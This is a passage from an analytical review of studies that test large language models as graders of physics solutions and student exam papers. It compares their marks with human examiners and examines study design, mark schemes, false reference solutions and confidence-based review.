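| Modern physics | 0.12 | Qualitative conclusion | 0.12 |
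| Optics | 0.13 | | |

The MAD was 0.09 in both Chinese and English. An error of 6 to 13 percentage points is similar to the gaps between the German graders, so the averaged judges look reasonably good at scoring whole solutions. They did worst in optics, which often depends on ray geometry, and in modern physics. Three other details would make the result easier to interpret:

- **The gap between the two experts in the same units.** A human agreement of 0.95 and a machine error of 0.09 aren't comparable.
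- **The bias.** The paper doesn't say whether the judges were too generous or too strict.
- **How the experts chose the steps.** If they graded steps that a judge had already marked out, the comparison would hide any disagreement about division.

Xu and colleagues describe a disagreement between GPT-5.2 and a human expert over one step of a solution written by an LLM. In the problem, two identical balls at temperatures T₀ and 2T₀ come into contact and reach 3T₀/2. The LLM calculated the entropy change of each ball from ΔS = mc ln(T_f/T_i), where m is the ball's mass, c its specific heat capacity, and T_i and T_f its initial and final temperatures. Adding the two changes gives mc ln(9/8), which is correct. GPT-5.2 gave the step 0.5 because the solution didn't explain the reversible path behind the formula. The human expert gave it 1 because the formula is standard and depends only on the initial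 and final states.

This is another dispute about the burden of proof, and physicists could reasonably take either side. Averaging the three judges' scores almost hides it. If the solution had four steps and the graders agreed about everything else, GPT-5.2's score would be 0.125 below the expert's, but the average would be only 0.04 below.

Two judges can give a solution the same average score while disagreeing about which steps are correct. In the film problem, GPT-5.2 graded the five steps 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.5. Suppose another judge gave 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.5. Both average 0.70, so comparing averages would show perfect agreement, even though the second judge rejected a correct derivation and approved the misread graph. A student who followed its feedback would change a correct formula and keep the value misread from the graph. Averaging over three judges can cancel out more errors, as can averaging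 over hundreds of solutions to rank models.

The published errors therefore support using the process score to estimate how good a set of solutions is, but they don't show that the judges can find the faulty step. To test that, researchers would have to have human experts and LLM judges grade the same steps and report how often the grades match, preferably separately for correct and faulty steps. Human experts are likely to agree less often with each other on that task, as the annotators in the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues did when they had to locate the first false step.

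### Letter grades on TPBench

In an early attempt at grading whole solutions, the problems were too hard for the grader. For *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) had ten LLMs each attempt 57 problems five times, producing 2,850 solutions. GPT-4o compared each solution with an expert's and gave it a letter grade from A (excellent, with few or no errors) to D (fundamentally wrong). The researchers chose GPT-4o for its low cost and described it in February 2025 as a mid-range model.

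They also checked the final answers without an LLM. Each solver had to write its answer as a short Python function, and a program ran both this function and the expert's on the same test values.

| Grade from GPT-4o | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 190 | 17.8% |
| B | 61 | 79 | 56.4% |
| C | 74 | 1,075 | 93.6% |
| D | 5 | 486 | 99.0% |

The table's rows add up to 1,020 correct answers, but the printed total is 972. The solve rates that Chung and colleagues publish for each model and level imply about 1,018, so the error is probably in the printed total. The paper's text also differs from the table on how many solutions are wrong. It gives 19.9% for A-graded solutions, compared with 17.8% in the table, and implies 83.7% for B-graded solutions, compared with 56.4% in the table.

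Chung and colleagues say that wrong answers often got an A because GPT-4o couldn't tell whether two complicated expressions were equivalent. They compared its grades with human grading and found them reasonably good on the two easiest of the five levels and unreliable on the two hardest. They give no figures for this comparison, but their other tables can be used to estimate how many wrong answers got an A. On the research-level problems, GPT-4o awarded 68 As, while the solve rates imply only about 22 correct answers. So at least 46 of those As, or about two thirds, went to solutions with a wrong answer. The overall figure is much lower, at 17.8%, because most of the As were for easier problems.

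The automatic check can't show whether GPT-4o judged the reasoning well. The 74 correct answers that received a C might include some reached by wrong reasoning, which a good grader should mark down, or sound solutions that GPT-4o misunderstood. An A could also be fair for a solution with one slip in the last line. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these error rates are weak evidence of how current graders perform. But a newer grader could have the same weakness on problems that are hard for it, and an average over all levels could hide it again.

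### Whether the human markers saw the machine's scores

A comparison with human marks is much less informative if the humans saw the machine's marks first, as a recent engineering benchmark illustrates. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) collected 696 problems in subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and developed a grader called EngJudge. They avoided uneven steps by requiring every solver to write its solution in the same eight labelled stages, from describing the problem to giving the final answer.

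An LLM judge marks each stage separately, starting from 10 points and deducting 2 to 10 for each error. A program then lowers the score of any stage that depends on a badly scored earlier one, so correct algebra based on a wrong equation loses marks. Like the discounting rule of Lv and colleagues, this conflicts with error-carried-forward marking, which gives credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake.

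Solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0 out of 10 when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored all eight stages in a single request, but 2.9 when the same judge used the full EngJudge procedure. Wasiq and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the leniency of single-request judging. The lower figure could equally mean that EngJudge is too harsh, and only a comparison with human marks can show which explanation is right.

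Their human study found a Pearson correlation of 0.975 and a MAD of 0.67 points out of 10. This appears to be strong support for EngJudge, but the nine engineering students who took part rated EngJudge's scores on four randomly selected questions instead of marking the solutions from scratch. A web page showed them each problem, the solution and EngJudge's score for every stage. Wasiq and colleagues call the study blinded, even though the students could see the scores they were meant to validate.

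People who see a number before making an estimate tend to move towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a student would have given a stage h points alone, EngJudge gave it m, and seeing m moves the student a fraction a of the way towards it. The student's mark becomes h + a(m − h), and the gap between the two marks shrinks to:

(1 − a) × |m − h|

If students moved their marks halfway toward EngJudge's scores, a real MAD of 1.34 points would appear as 0.67. The study can't show how far students moved their marks, because it has no marks from students who hadn't seen EngJudge's scores.

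The high correlation is another reason for caution. Random error in human marks limits how high it can be, so students who marked independently of the machine would need a reliability of at least 0.975², or 0.95, to produce it. The instructors in the study by Tang and colleagues reached 0.94 with their checklist. Engineering students might match that if the solutions differed widely in quality, but anchoring is a simpler explanation.

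In a second test, Wasiq and colleagues hid the labels and had evaluators compare EngJudge's adjusted score with a plain average of the eight stages. The evaluators preferred the adjusted score in 66.7% of cases. If each of the nine students made one choice, six preferred it, and random choices would produce at least six about a quarter of the time.

Independent marking takes more work but is not complicated, as the two graders in the German Olympiad study showed. Xu and colleagues say that their second expert worked independently on 400 solutions, but they do not say whether the experts could see the LLM judges' scores. Yu and colleagues report the expert's marks but do not describe how the expert produced them.

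Having experts review a machine's marks can still be a useful test if teachers will use the grader that way, since it shows how often they would accept its decisions. A better study would have experts mark each solution alone, then see the machine's marks and reasons and revise their own marks if they wished. Their original marks would be used to measure agreement with the machine. The revisions would show how often the machine had caught something they missed, but some would come from anchoring on the machine's marks, so another expert who hadn't seen either mark would have to judge the changes.

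## Language models marking students' exam papers

Students' exam papers are harder for a computer to mark than solutions written by language models. Most are handwritten, with crossings-out, rough sketches and working that continues several pages later, and students explain far less than language models do. But these papers already have official marks, which were used to decide who passed or who won a place on a team.

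Pathak and colleagues compared such marks with those of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that can read images, in a study from August 2026. The model marked 520 submissions by 416 people, 10,364 scanned pages in all:

| Exam | Students | Pages | Question parts | What the marks decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Physics Olympiad, theory exam | 350 | 5,600 | 4,200 | Who attends the selection camp |
| Indian Physics Olympiad, selection camp | 26 | 4,164 | 1,898 | The national team of five |
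| University quantum mechanics exam | 40 | 600 | 960 | The course grade |

At the camp, each candidate took two theory exams and three experimental ones.

The researchers erased all visible marks and comments from the scans. They gave GPT-5.5 the questions, the worked solutions and the official mark schemes, which covered partial credit, common errors, alternative routes and errors carried forward. The model returned a mark and a comment for each part of each question.

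The language model marked every paper twice. After the first round, the researchers studied where its marks differed from the official ones, rewrote the criteria for three questions and revised the general instructions. In the second round, the model had to work through long papers page by page, record where it found the evidence for each mark and report a confidence level. The researchers did not give it the official marks or its own marks from the first round.

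The official marks still influenced the second round, because the researchers wrote the new instructions after studying disagreements on the same papers. Some of the improvement may not carry over to other exams, and Pathak and colleagues say it should be confirmed on papers not used in the revision. Until then, the first round is the safer guide to how the model would do on a new exam. The study also has no independent human re-marking to compare with the model's marks.

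### Total marks and selection

The model's total marks correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and 0.93 to 0.96 in the second. Although these ranges are similar, the marks themselves changed substantially. The MAD fell from 7.1% to 4.8% on the Olympiad theory exam, and from 9.4% to 3.8% on the quantum mechanics exam. For quantum mechanics, the model's marks would have given 26 of the 40 students their official course grade in the first round and 34 in the second.

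At the selection camp, the model's top five were the official team in both rounds, though in a different order. The chance of picking that team at random from the 26 candidates is 1 in 65,780. But this is a single selection, and if the gap between fifth and sixth place was wide, much rougher marking would have produced the same team. Each candidate's total also combined five exams, so marking errors could cancel out.

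The earlier theory exam is a harder test of the model's marking. About 35 to 40 of the 350 students go on to the camp, and in both rounds only 31 of the official top 40 were also in the model's top 40. If the model's marks had decided 40 places, nine students would have lost theirs to nine others. The second round cut the MAD by a third and raised the overlap between the two top tens from three students to seven, but it did not improve the overlap between the two top 40s.

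Automated marking of a whole physics exam was much less accurate two years earlier. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) used exam papers from 252 engineering students at ETH Zurich. A program converted the handwriting into LaTeX, and GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, dealt with whatever the program couldn't read. GPT-4 then marked the text ten times, and the researchers averaged the results.

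GPT-4's marks had a correlation of about 0.68 with the teaching assistants' total marks. According to the published pass-or-fail figures, 94 students passed on GPT-4's marks, including 89 of the 179 who officially passed. The model could therefore confirm some passes, but a fail from it was very weak evidence that the student had failed.

The biggest obstacle was reading the exam papers. Crossed-out work sometimes appeared in the transcribed text as part of a student's solution. GPT-4V described one student's temperature–entropy diagram as having a vertical axis labelled "I", perhaps for intensity. On the exam's two drawing questions, the model's marks did not correlate with the assistants'.

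GPT-5.5 could read this kind of material much better. One Olympiad student derived the right formula but copied it into the summary box with a factor of two wrong. The model found the derivation and gave full marks, as the examiner had. It also found sketches that another student had drawn pages away from the answer box. But the exams and mark schemes differ too much to attribute the whole improvement since 2024 to better models.

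### Agreement on individual parts

Agreement on single parts of questions was much weaker than agreement on totals. Camp experiments were the most difficult:

| Exam | Same mark, round 1 | Same mark, round 2 | More than one mark apart, round 1 | More than one mark apart, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad theory exam | 61% | 71% | 15% | 8% |
| Camp theory | 70% | 75% | 8% | 6% |
| Camp experiments | 45% | 56% | 25% | 14% |
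| Quantum mechanics | 63% | 69% | 8% | 4% |
| All 7,058 parts | 63% | 70% | 13% | 7% |

Even 70% overstates how well the model handles partial credit, because many parts earn either nothing or full marks. In the second round, the model gave zero to 80% of the parts that the examiners gave zero, and full marks to 87% of the parts they gave full marks. Where the examiners gave partial credit, the model gave the same mark in only 24.6% of cases in the first round and 32.8% in the second.

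The model usually recognised when work deserved partial credit, but had difficulty deciding how much to give. In the second round, it gave partial credit to 86% of the parts for which the examiners had done so. When both the model and the examiners gave partial credit, their marks differed by an average of 0.92 in the first round and 0.72 in the second, on exams that usually award marks in steps of 0.5.

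Together, these percentages imply that between a fifth and a third of all parts earned partial credit. These parts carry 40% of the available marks, so they count for more than their share of the parts.

As in the HiPhO comparison, errors on separate parts can cancel out in the total. Kortemeyer and colleagues publish an extreme case from the thermodynamics exam. On a problem worth 15 points, with 22 separate criteria, GPT-4 gave one student an average of 11.54 points over ten runs. The teaching assistants gave 11.5. They had accepted 17 of the student's steps and rejected five:

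| | Points available | Points from GPT-4 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the assistants accepted | 11.5 | 8.85 | 77% |
| Steps the assistants rejected | 3.5 | 2.69 | 77% |

GPT-4 gave this student's correct steps no larger a share of the points than the wrong ones. Awarding 77% of the points for every criterion would have produced the same total. This is only one student's exam, but across all 252 students, GPT-4's marks for different criteria were also much more strongly correlated with each other than the assistants' marks were. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest that the model judged solutions as a whole and could barely separate one step from another.

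### Types of question and recurring disagreements

The size of the disagreement also depended on the type of work. Bias and MAD here are percentages of the maximum mark for each part:

| Type of question | Parts | Bias, round 1 | Bias, round 2 | MAD, round 1 | MAD, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation of concepts | 706 | +13.3 | +4.3 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
| Diagrams and sketches | 1,082 | +3.8 | +2.5 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
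| Numerical answers | 1,978 | +4.7 | +0.7 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Derivations | 2,876 | +4.8 | +2.3 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| Data and graphs | 416 | +3.3 | +4.4 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

The MAD is the sum of the model's generous and strict errors, and the bias is the generous errors minus the strict ones, so we can calculate each type of error from these two figures. For written explanations in the first round, generous errors averaged 15.0% of the maximum mark and strict errors 1.7%. In the second round, they averaged 7.5% and 3.2%. The new instructions halved the excess credit, but the model also withheld about twice as much of the credit that the examiners had given.

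The improvement on written explanations may depend heavily on one eight-mark question about thermodynamic reasoning in the Olympiad theory exam. The researchers rewrote the criteria for this question and two others. If it counts as a single part, as the paper's description suggests, its 350 answers make up about half of the 706 in this category.

Data and graphs had the lowest MAD, even though the camp experiments had the worst exact agreement and both figures seem to describe the same 416 parts. This is probably because these parts are worth more marks, so a one-mark error is a smaller percentage of the total. In the second round, about five sixths of the remaining error on these parts came from giving too much credit.

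When the model recorded its experimental marks in smaller components, such as the quality of a table or the slope of a graph, 77% matched the examiners' marks exactly. Using smaller components increased agreement partly because a component worth half a mark leaves little room to disagree.

Pathak and colleagues identify several recurring sources of disagreement, though they don't count how often each occurred:

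- **Credit for plausible but worthless work.** GPT-5.5 sometimes gave marks for suitable-looking symbols, text or diagrams that the examiners considered worth nothing. In these cases it awarded about one mark on average.
- **Overvalued final answers.** An answer that looked right could earn too much credit despite serious errors in the reasoning.
- **Errors carried forward.** The model could recognise an earlier mistake but then apply the carried-forward rule differently from the examiner.
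- **Missing diagram features.** It read many diagrams correctly but could miss a required label, scale, curve or relative position.
- **Inconsistent experimental evidence.** A table, a graph and a conclusion can each look acceptable when the data don't support the fitted line or the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The model was weakest where a mark depended on whether these pieces supported one another.

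In a few cases, the model also awarded smaller fractions of a mark than the scheme allowed, which a conventional program could easily detect.

### How detailed a mark scheme should be

One of the rewritten questions asked quantum mechanics students to explain Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers. Each step applies an operation O, called the oracle, and then another operation, D. The combined operation, G = DO, rotates the computer's state by an angle 2θ towards the target item. Students had to draw this rotation and describe it mathematically, for three marks.

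The original scheme gave one mark for a correct diagram with its symbols explained and two for a detailed mathematical description. For incomplete answers, it told the grader to decide on an appropriate mark. The rewritten scheme replaced this with five criteria:

- 0.5 for labelling the axes with the target state and the state perpendicular to it
- 0.5 for showing the rotation by 2θ
- 0.5 for defining the perpendicular state
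- 0.5 for the action of O
- 1 for the action of G

One student drew a circuit and described the oracle in words but left out the rotation diagram. GPT-5.5 gave this answer 2 marks under the original scheme and 0.5, the official mark, under the new one. Its second comment correctly says the rotation is missing, but also says the student didn't give the mathematical action of O or G, so it isn't clear which criterion earned the half mark.

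Over all 40 answers, the new criteria reduced the MAD from 1.1 to 0.4 marks and raised exact agreement from 15% to 45%. The MAD for the rewritten thermodynamics question from the Olympiad exam also fell, from 38% to 17% of the maximum mark. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers re-marked only 72 answers on which the model had disagreed strongly with the examiners. Some of those errors were probably due to chance and would have disappeared on a second marking anyway.

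The third question asked camp candidates to draw a thermodynamic cycle on a temperature–entropy graph. Although GPT-5.5 had the correct graph in the worked solution, it often gave the half mark for shape to graphs that curved the wrong way. After the researchers specified which lines had to be vertical and how the others had to curve, the model stopped giving the mark to the wrongly curved graphs they had identified.

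These three questions account for only about 3.6% of the marks on the exams, so most of the overall improvement must have other causes. Page-by-page marking and the requirement to locate evidence are likely causes, but the researchers changed both at once, so the results can't separate their effects.

The 2024 thermodynamics study might appear to contradict the Grover result, since Kortemeyer and colleagues had so much trouble with a detailed scheme that they abandoned it after one problem. The detail didn't reduce agreement, however. They had GPT-4 mark that problem in three ways and compared its totals with the assistants', using R², the square of the Pearson correlation:

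| What GPT-4 had to return | R² |
|---|---|
| A mark for each of 22 criteria | 0.58 |
| A mark for each of five parts | 0.56 |
| One mark for the whole problem | 0.43 |

When marking against the 22 criteria, GPT-4 often skipped some of them or awarded more points than were available, and the program had to repeat the request until it got a complete and valid table. The R² of 0.58 therefore covers only the attempts that succeeded. When asked for a single total, GPT-4 could add incorrectly. In one run, it listed marks of 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for the five parts, which add up to 11, but reported a total of 11.5, which happened to match the assistants' mark.

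A marking scheme can be detailed because it requires many decisions at once or because it explains each one clearly. GPT-4 struggled with the number of decisions. Many of the 22 criteria also ended with an instruction to give fewer points for minor errors, without defining "minor". The Grover criteria required only five decisions on one part of a question, and each named something specific the answer had to contain. GPT-5.5 is also much newer and probably better at keeping track of a long list.

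Kortemeyer and colleagues proposed keeping the detailed scheme but submitting one part of a problem at a time. Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, did this on the same exam with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. They also tried to improve the criteria by looking for odd patterns in the model's marks, such as a step on which stronger students did worse than weaker ones. When they rewrote the suspicious criteria without consulting the assistants' marks, agreement fell slightly. The method also missed copying errors in two criteria.

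Revisions based on the model's mistakes have worked better. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (Chen and Wan, 2024) tested GPT-4o on typed explanations from an introductory mechanics course. Each of the three questions had three criteria, each scored 0 or 1. The model marked every answer five times without a reference solution, and the researchers used the most common result.

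On a question about a ball launched by a spring, GPT-4o gave no credit to students who left out the spring's final energy, although that energy was zero. It also penalised students who measured height from a different starting point. After the researchers added notes about both cases, the share of answers on which GPT-4o disagreed with both human graders fell from 21.7% to 9.6%.

Adding explanations to the marking scheme did not always improve GPT-4o's agreement with graders. On a question about colliding boulders, it matched the two graders on all three criteria in 62% and 61% of answers when the scheme included the instructors' explanations. With the plain criteria and the most common of five results, it matched them in 64% and 70%. With notes on GPT-4o's own mistakes instead of the instructors' explanations, it matched them in 66% and 77%. Chen and Wan think the instructors' explanations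 overemphasised certain ways of writing the answer.

Chen and Wan put GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders at 70–80%, similar to the 70–74% between the graders themselves. With the best instructions for each question, its agreement with individual graders ranged from 66% to 82%. The researchers left out ten students who solved the boulder problem by another correct method, which made the marking easier. As in the Indian study, they tested the revised criteria on the same answers that had prompted the revisions. An exam board could avoid this problem by using one batch of papers to improve the scheme and another to test it.

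### Deciding which marks to trust

If a program could tell which of its marks were doubtful, examiners could check those and accept the rest. Chen and Wan measured doubt by how much GPT-4o's five results varied. If each different set of marks appears in a proportion pᵢ of the runs, the normalised entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 5

This measure is 0 when all five runs agree and 1 when all five differ. A four-to-one split gives 0.31 and a three-to-two split gives 0.42. With Chen and Wan's threshold of 0.4, a person therefore reviews every answer on which fewer than four runs agree.

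They report that reviewing 10–15% of answers would find about 40% of the potentially wrong marks, meaning those that differed from both human graders' marks. This is based on small numbers. On the spring question with the improved criteria, for example, the review would have found three of seven such marks. In *Artificial Intelligence Makes the Grade*, a news article about the study, Curtis estimates that this approach would cut the time an instructor spends on 100 answers from two or three hours to 15 or 20 minutes.

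Kortemeyer and Nöhl used a method from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests. Item response theory predicts how likely a student is to get each step right. If θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the step and a is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones, the expected credit is:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−a(θ − b))]

A program estimates all these values from the model's own marks. It then measures the uncertainty of each mark as the gap between the expected credit and the credit the model gave. Take a step with a = 2 and b = 0:

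| Student | Expected credit | Credit from the model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (θ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Strong (θ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Weak (θ = −1) | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With a limit of 0.5, the program accepts the first mark and sends the others to a person. This catches surprising errors but not plausible ones. If the strong student in the first row got the step wrong, the program would accept the undeserved credit because it fits her other results. It would also send the weak student's mark for review even if she had solved the step correctly. The predictions come from the model's own marks, so they can't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently.

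With this limit alone, the program accepted 80% of the marks, and R² with the assistants' marks was 0.72. The researchers then added a rule that only a person could mark a step wrong. Under this rule, the program accepted 50% of the marks and R² rose to 0.91. At these settings, a step counted as fully correct if the model gave it more than 10% credit. Stricter settings raised R² to 0.96, with 21% of the marks accepted. Because the program cannot take marks away under this rule, any errors left in the accepted marks are in the student's favour.

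The way Kortemeyer and Nöhl calculated R² probably exaggerates the improvement. Under the new rule, the program's total for a student is the number of points for accepted steps, and the assistants' total covers the same steps, so both totals tend to rise with the number of accepted steps. R² can therefore be high even if the program fails to identify which accepted steps are wrong. The proportion of accepted steps that the assistants also marked correct is a more direct measure.

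In the Indian study, GPT-5.5 labelled each mark with its confidence. The MAD was lower for high-confidence marks than for the others, at 6.0% versus 17.0% on the Olympiad theory exam and 5.3% versus 27.1% on the camp's theory papers.

Pathak and colleagues then asked what would happen if examiners accepted every high-confidence mark that the model had not flagged for review. At the selection camp, they would have accepted the model's marks for 1,724 of the 1,898 parts, leaving 174 for people to check. Of the accepted marks, 87 differed from the official score by more than one mark.

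Judging from the percentages for the camp exams, roughly 147 parts had errors of that size. Checking 9% of the parts would therefore have caught about 40% of the large errors, over four times as many as checking the same number at random. This is close to what Chen and Wan found with a much older model and a different measure of confidence. It would still have left 87 large errors, more than three per candidate, in a competition where small differences can decide who makes the team.

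## What the grader is given: mark schemes, correct answers and false answers

An LLM grader's prompt may contain only the question and the solution, or also a mark scheme, a correct answer or examples of marked work. Several studies have had models mark the same solutions with different inputs. Their results help to separate a model's ability to check the physics from its ability to compare a solution with an answer in the prompt, which an overall score combines.

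### Marking with and without a mark scheme

In an early test of this kind at University College London in 2024, Mok and colleagues had GPT-4 write three solutions to each of 30 undergraduate problems in classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. Four graduate students marked all 90 solutions. Four LLMs then marked them, once given only the number of marks each part was worth and once given the mark scheme.

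The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's marks, plotted against the average human marks. The table uses those lines to estimate the mark each model would give a poor solution (20% from the humans) and a good one (80%).

| Model | Poor solution, no scheme | Poor solution, with scheme | Good solution, no scheme | Good solution, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 64% | 92% | 91% |
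| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 62% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 51% | 90% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 25% | 87% | 81% |

Without the mark scheme, all four models gave more than half marks to solutions that human graders considered nearly worthless. The scheme nearly eliminated this overmarking in GPT-4 but not in the other three. It had less effect on how the models ranked the solutions, as the Pearson correlation with the human marks rose by only 0.085 on average.

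One 14-mark problem asked for the electric field near a charged line. A solution left out the horizontal part of the field, on the wrong assumption that it cancelled to zero. Without the mark scheme, three of the models gave this solution 13, 11 and 13 marks. The scheme has five marks for the horizontal part, so the solution could earn at most nine, but Claude still gave it 11 with the scheme in the prompt.

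With the mark scheme, GPT-4 gave the same solution 4 marks, which was probably too harsh. It gave no marks for evaluating the integral, although the solution's expression for the vertical part is correct. The expression looks strange because it contains 0.141047… divided by √π, which equals 1/(4π).

GPT-4 made a similar mistake on a problem about a mass hanging from a rope wound round a disc. The mark scheme gives the acceleration as mg/(m + ½M), and the solution had an unsimplified expression that reduces to the equivalent 2mg/(M + 2m). GPT-4 labelled the final expressions incorrect and awarded 2 marks out of 7, even though the prompt included an instruction to allow equivalent forms. A symbolic equivalence test would have shown that the two answers were equal.

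Mok and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 grades a problem better if it can solve it. Their evidence is that, without the mark scheme, GPT-4 was most generous to its own worst solutions. But this restates the leniency shown in the table, and the researchers acknowledge that a grader who praised everything would produce the same pattern.

### Three solutions in one prompt

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) continued this work at the same university. In March 2025, six models marked 54 solutions that GPT-4o had written to 18 of the earlier problems. Without a mark scheme, the models again over-marked severely. For a solution that people marked at 20%, the line fitted to GPT-4o's marks predicts a mark of 94%. The line for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model and the least generous of the six, predicts 55%.

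The researchers say that the models graded much less reliably without a scheme, and they dropped that condition from later tests. Their own figures are more mixed. These are the five models with complete results:

| Model | MAD, no scheme | MAD, with scheme | Correlation, no scheme | Correlation, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.0% | 19.1% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.3% | 20.8% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
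| o1 | 17.5% | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.7% | 17.9% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini-high | 13.9% | 11.3% | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The mark scheme helped GPT-4o and o3-mini-high. For the other three models, the MAD stayed about the same or got slightly worse, and the correlations fell sharply.

With the mark scheme, most of the models barely distinguished good work from bad, and their marks rose by only one to three percentage points when the human mark rose by ten. The length of the prompt, which held three solutions to a problem as well as the scheme, may have contributed. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that the first solution sets a standard that affects the marks for the next two, and that models attend less to material in the middle of a long prompt.

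In January 2026 they had newer models mark the same kind of solutions one at a time, always with the scheme:

| Model | MAD | Correlation | Estimated mark for a 20% solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 0.81 | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2% | 0.92 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 7.6% | 0.92 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.5% | 0.87 | 21% |

This is a big improvement, but the researchers changed the models and the prompt together, so we can't tell how much came from separating the solutions. The 2024 study gives some reason to doubt that sharing a prompt was the main problem. Mok and colleagues also put three solutions in each prompt, so that the models would mark them consistently, and GPT-4 with the mark scheme still used nearly the whole range of marks. Having one model mark the same solutions separately and together would answer the question with little extra work.

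Donaldson and colleagues also handwrote perfect and flawed solutions. Most of the models that could read images marked the perfect ones almost exactly as a person did, but made much larger errors on the flawed ones. One flawed solution used 0.16 m for a plate separation of 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried the error forward and gave 4 marks out of 5, while the human marker gave 1. Many examiners would agree with Gemini's mark. When the flaw was a missing step with nothing to interpret, every model gave the same 7 marks out of 13.

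### Correct and false reference solutions

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues at Durham University gave LLM graders reference solutions that were wrong. Their March 2026 paper, *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, compares marking across physics questions, essays and plots. They use "criterion-referenceability" to mean how far the features that justify a mark can be spelled out, inspected and applied consistently.

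The physics questions came in two sets. The first had 771 Durham exam questions, and the people who wrote them supplied the human marks. The second had 1,151 school and textbook questions, and the human mark was the majority vote of three markers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers, because newer models would have got nearly everything right. Five models then marked the answers: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The researchers also averaged the five marks to make a "committee".

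| Questions | Reference in the prompt | MAD, range over models | MAD, committee | Spearman correlation, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exams | None | 20.2–25.0% | 21.6% | 0.70 |
| School and textbook | None | 9.2–18.5% | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| School and textbook | Correct solution | 6.5–11.2% | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| School and textbook | False solution | 21.6–38.4% | 31.6% | 0.77 |

The human markers differed from their own majority vote by 5.1% on average. Two independent markers would probably differ from each other by more, since each of the three markers contributed to the vote. The lower errors in the second set are weak evidence about how well partial credit is graded, because most of those questions were worth only one or two marks.

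A correct solution seems to have helped only with imperfect answers. On the 652 answers that the humans gave full marks, the committee's MAD was 7.9% without a solution and 8.4% with one. Its MAD on the other 499 answers, calculated from these figures and the overall averages, fell from about 19% to 8%.

To make the false solutions, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 alter the correct answer, for example by reversing a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. When grading with these false solutions, the models withheld on average between 29% and 60% of the marks on answers that deserved full marks. In five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the humans had marked as perfect.

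The correlation worsened much less than the MAD because wrong answers still tended to get low marks, but a student could lose every mark for a correct answer.

The models were partly following their prompt, which told them to compare the answer with the supplied solution and be strict, but also to credit a correct alternative method. It also asked for only a number, with no reasoning. When the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 reason step by step before giving a mark, its MAD with false solutions fell from 36.9% to 25.3%. But a separate DeepSeek model that reasons by default had a MAD of 39.1%, slightly worse than V3.2 without the added reasoning, so extra reasoning does not reliably reduce the error.

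All five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans marked zero when the models had no correct solution to compare against. When they were given one, this happened only twice. One of the 13 answers was to a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 had included the weight of the water but left out the pressure of the air above it, so its answer was nearly seven times too small.

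When given the correct solution, the models unanimously gave zero to 12 answers that deserved full marks, up from 9 without it. These included estimates with a range of acceptable values and explanations in unexpected words. The solutions did not include a tolerance, and in one case the models rejected 9.361 yards as the difference between 100 metres and 100 yards because the textbook rounds it to 9.4.

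Disagreement between the models can help a person decide which answers to check first. When the models marked the school and textbook questions without being given a solution, the 20% of answers on which they disagreed most contained 59% of the committee's total error. But if all the models receive the same false solution and all give zero, this method won't flag the answer.

### Marked examples, essays and plots

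In the same study, Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of showing graders marked examples, but only on essays about the history and philosophy of physics. They had 55 scripts of five short essays each. Five people marked every script out of 100, and the five models marked the scripts with no guidance, with a mark scheme, and with the scheme plus five marked scripts of varying quality.

| Input | Committee MAD, out of 100 | Spearman correlation with human average |
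|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Scheme | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Scheme and marked examples | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The examples cut the MAD by three quarters, but the models still couldn't rank the essays as the humans did. They had learned what marks people usually give. In the published prompt, the examples' marks run from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, covering the 5th to the 95th percentile. A program that gave every essay 13.4 without reading it would therefore be within about a mark of the human average most of the time.

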